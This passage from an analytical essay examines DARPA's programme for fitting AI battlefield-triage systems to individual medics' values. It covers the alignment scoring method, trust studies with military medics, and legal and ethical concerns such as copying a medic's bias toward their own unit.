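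Distance = √((option's merit score − medic's merit score)² + (option's affiliation score − medic's affiliation score)²)

Suppose a speeding driver crashes into a truck from another unit. The driver and a passenger in the truck have equally serious injuries, and only one can have treatment first. Two medics, Reed and Cole, both belong to the driver's unit. Reed cares a good deal about blame and little about units, with scores of 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Cole has 0.3 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation. With invented scores for the two options, the calculation gives:

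| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Reed | Distance from Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Treat the passenger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

Reed's machine would treat the passenger first and Cole's would treat the driver. The other two attributes would not change either choice, because both options involve the same danger and the same amount of searching.

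The last step is an alignment score, which measures how closely the machine's decisions reflect the person's attributes. DARPA suggested a scale from 0 to 1 but left the formula to its contractors. One simple formula would divide the distance between two profiles by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. Reed's machine would then score 1 with Reed and 0.45 with Cole. DARPA hoped such a score would predict how much each medic trusted the machine.

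Scoring the options separately reduces the effect of a language model's own biases, though it would be simpler to describe the medic's values to the model and let it choose. Kitware (2025) reports that these biases impaired earlier methods based on language models. Adams and colleagues found, for example, that models had trouble following a prompt describing someone who scored low on every moral value. Most models in the kidney study refused to ration by blame, so they might not follow a profile like Reed's. Separate scoring also lets engineers switch from Reed's profile to Cole's without running the language model again.

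The method is still imprecise. Adams and colleagues tested it on chatbot replies to moral questions from Reddit and on a second set of replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Their largest model picked the reply closest to the target profile 59 per cent of the time on the first set and 68 per cent on the second, where guessing would be right about half the time. That model is now old, and neither test involved triage, so the figures may be a poor guide to how well a current system would match a medic's values.

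### What military medical staff preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics. They report results for 64. Participants completed the attribute test and then saw decisions by AI systems. One system had a profile close to the participant's, another had a very different profile, and a baseline system had no profile. Participants rated their trust in each system and had to choose which they would delegate to.

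CACI, the company that ran the evaluation, did not build the systems, according to DARPA (2023), although two Kitware researchers worked on the study with McVay. The fitted systems matched their target profiles better than the baseline did, both for each of the four attributes alone and for combinations taken from real participants.

Participants trusted a system more when its decisions fitted their own attributes, but the effect was small. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems were fitted on one attribute and 0.23 when they were fitted on several. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). In a random pair of trust ratings, the better-aligned system would have the higher rating roughly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if alignment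 made no difference. DARPA's original goals, which used a slightly different kind of correlation, were 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second.

The forced-choice results look much more impressive. Participants preferred the fitted system to the baseline 85 per cent of the time, meeting DARPA's goal for the second phase. The two sets of results are compatible because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Each participant also compares both systems, so it doesn't matter that some trust machines more than others do.

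However, a medic who would never let a machine choose between two wounded soldiers still had to pick one of the systems, so the 85 per cent doesn't measure how many participants would delegate a real decision to either. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) blurs the distinction between preferring a system and delegating to it by describing the goal as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI.

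An earlier pilot for the programme, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about what this trust is based on. In the pilot, 263 civilians without medical training made triage choices and then rated a decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 for participants from one recruitment site and 0.15 for those from another, similar to the result for military staff. They had little basis for judging whether a triage decision was sound, but they still trusted a decision-maker more when it agreed with them.

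Smith and colleagues also suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine, but the combined effect of agreement and explanation was not statistically significant. An army therefore shouldn't assume that a good explanation will make medics trust a fitted machine more.

### A fitted machine or a human colleague

DARPA's original design included a human triage professional. Other professionals would read the human's decisions alongside the machines' without knowing which was which, and say whom they would delegate to. McVay and colleagues present comparisons only between machines, which don't show whether Reed would rather delegate to a machine with Reed's priorities or to Cole, who has different priorities but is a trained medic.

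Research on people's general attitudes is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, including medical and military ones. They also cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, partly because they thought a machine was less likely to pursue its own interests. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, a study of medical triage, people trusted a human doctor more than an AI one, but the difference shrank when the AI seemed more human. None of these studies shows how much more willing people would be to delegate to a machine fitted to their own values.

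In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial using DARPA's methods with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) describes how researchers measured the medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and virtual reality, then showed them the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't. The medics learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI. Their attitudes to machines therefore couldn't affect the result, which makes this a good test of whether people want to delegate to someone who shares their priorities. But it can't show whether medics would knowingly delegate to a machine. Dstl's account gives no results.

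Evidence from DARPA's second phase is still limited. That phase began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity and decisions involving several attributes at once, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. McVay and colleagues' results on combined attributes appear to come from this phase, but they list cyber defence as future work. They also report that the attribute test predicted some of what people did in a virtual-reality emergency, such as the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the test measures more than how people answer written questions, although McVay and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were.

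### Copying a medic's faults

Cole's machine treats the driver first because the driver belongs to Cole's unit. Some people would call this loyalty, others favouritism. *ALIGN* (2025) describes an earlier set of triage attributes, in which favouring one's own group counted as a sign of unfairness. "Affiliation focus" is a more neutral name for much the same behaviour. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, a machine fitted to Cole would leave out some of Cole's random errors but keep the consistent bias.

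Copying such a preference could also break the law. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. Dstl's example of merit focus is a choice between treating an injured attacker and a victim. If the attacker is an enemy soldier with the more urgent injuries, the medic must treat the attacker first, whatever the medic's profile. Researchers can make the injuries in a test scenario comparable so that only the medic's values determine who is treated first, but a real medic will seldom find two patients with equally urgent wounds.

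A machine can also share a medic's values and make bad decisions. Suppose 90 out of 100 triage choices depend only on which patient will die sooner without treatment, and the other ten depend on values. A machine fitted to Reed's values gets 80 per cent of the medical choices right and matches Reed on all ten of the others, so it makes 82 choices that Reed would want. A machine with different values gets 90 per cent of the medical choices right and matches Reed on only five of the others, but it makes 86 choices that Reed would want, so it is better by Reed's own standards.

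*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Delegating every kind of problem to a machine requires almost perfect agreement on values, but it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of problem to a machine with quite different values if it is more accurate or has better options available. The main tests in DARPA's In the Moment program were not designed to measure much of this accuracy. DARPA planned to give the algorithms the relevant information in a form they could process directly, so that poor perception would not limit them. A machine in the field would have to detect for itself that the quiet patient was bleeding internally.

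If Reed has a low score for personal safety, Reed will go to a casualty under fire and may die there. Engineers can give a machine the same score, but the machine has no life to risk. For people who think moral commitment is more than output, it has copied Reed's choice without Reed's courage. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* raises the concern, about DARPA's programme, that families may want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death did their best or feels regret. The colonel in DARPA's example could feel regret and answer for the death, but might never have thought about the patient before the machine decided.

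DARPA can reply that an army does not have to copy any particular medic. In 2022 Turek argued that "one-size-fits-all" values would not work because situations and commanders' intentions change. The call for proposals asked for attributes that people could understand, partly so that they could choose decision-makers to suit a situation. A hospital that treats the wounded from both sides could set affiliation focus to zero, even if most of its medics favoured their own unit. It could set a high score for searching when many casualties were probably out of sight, and a lower one when they were all in one place.

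This is a good answer to the objection that the machine would copy a medic's faults, since a number in a profile is easier to inspect and change than a medic's habit. But the machine is then no longer fitted to the medic. Cole would be delegating to a machine designed to leave out one of Cole's priorities, and the programme's results suggest that Cole would trust it less. The correlation is weak, however. If alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust, correcting a medic's bias may reduce that medic's trust in the machine only slightly.
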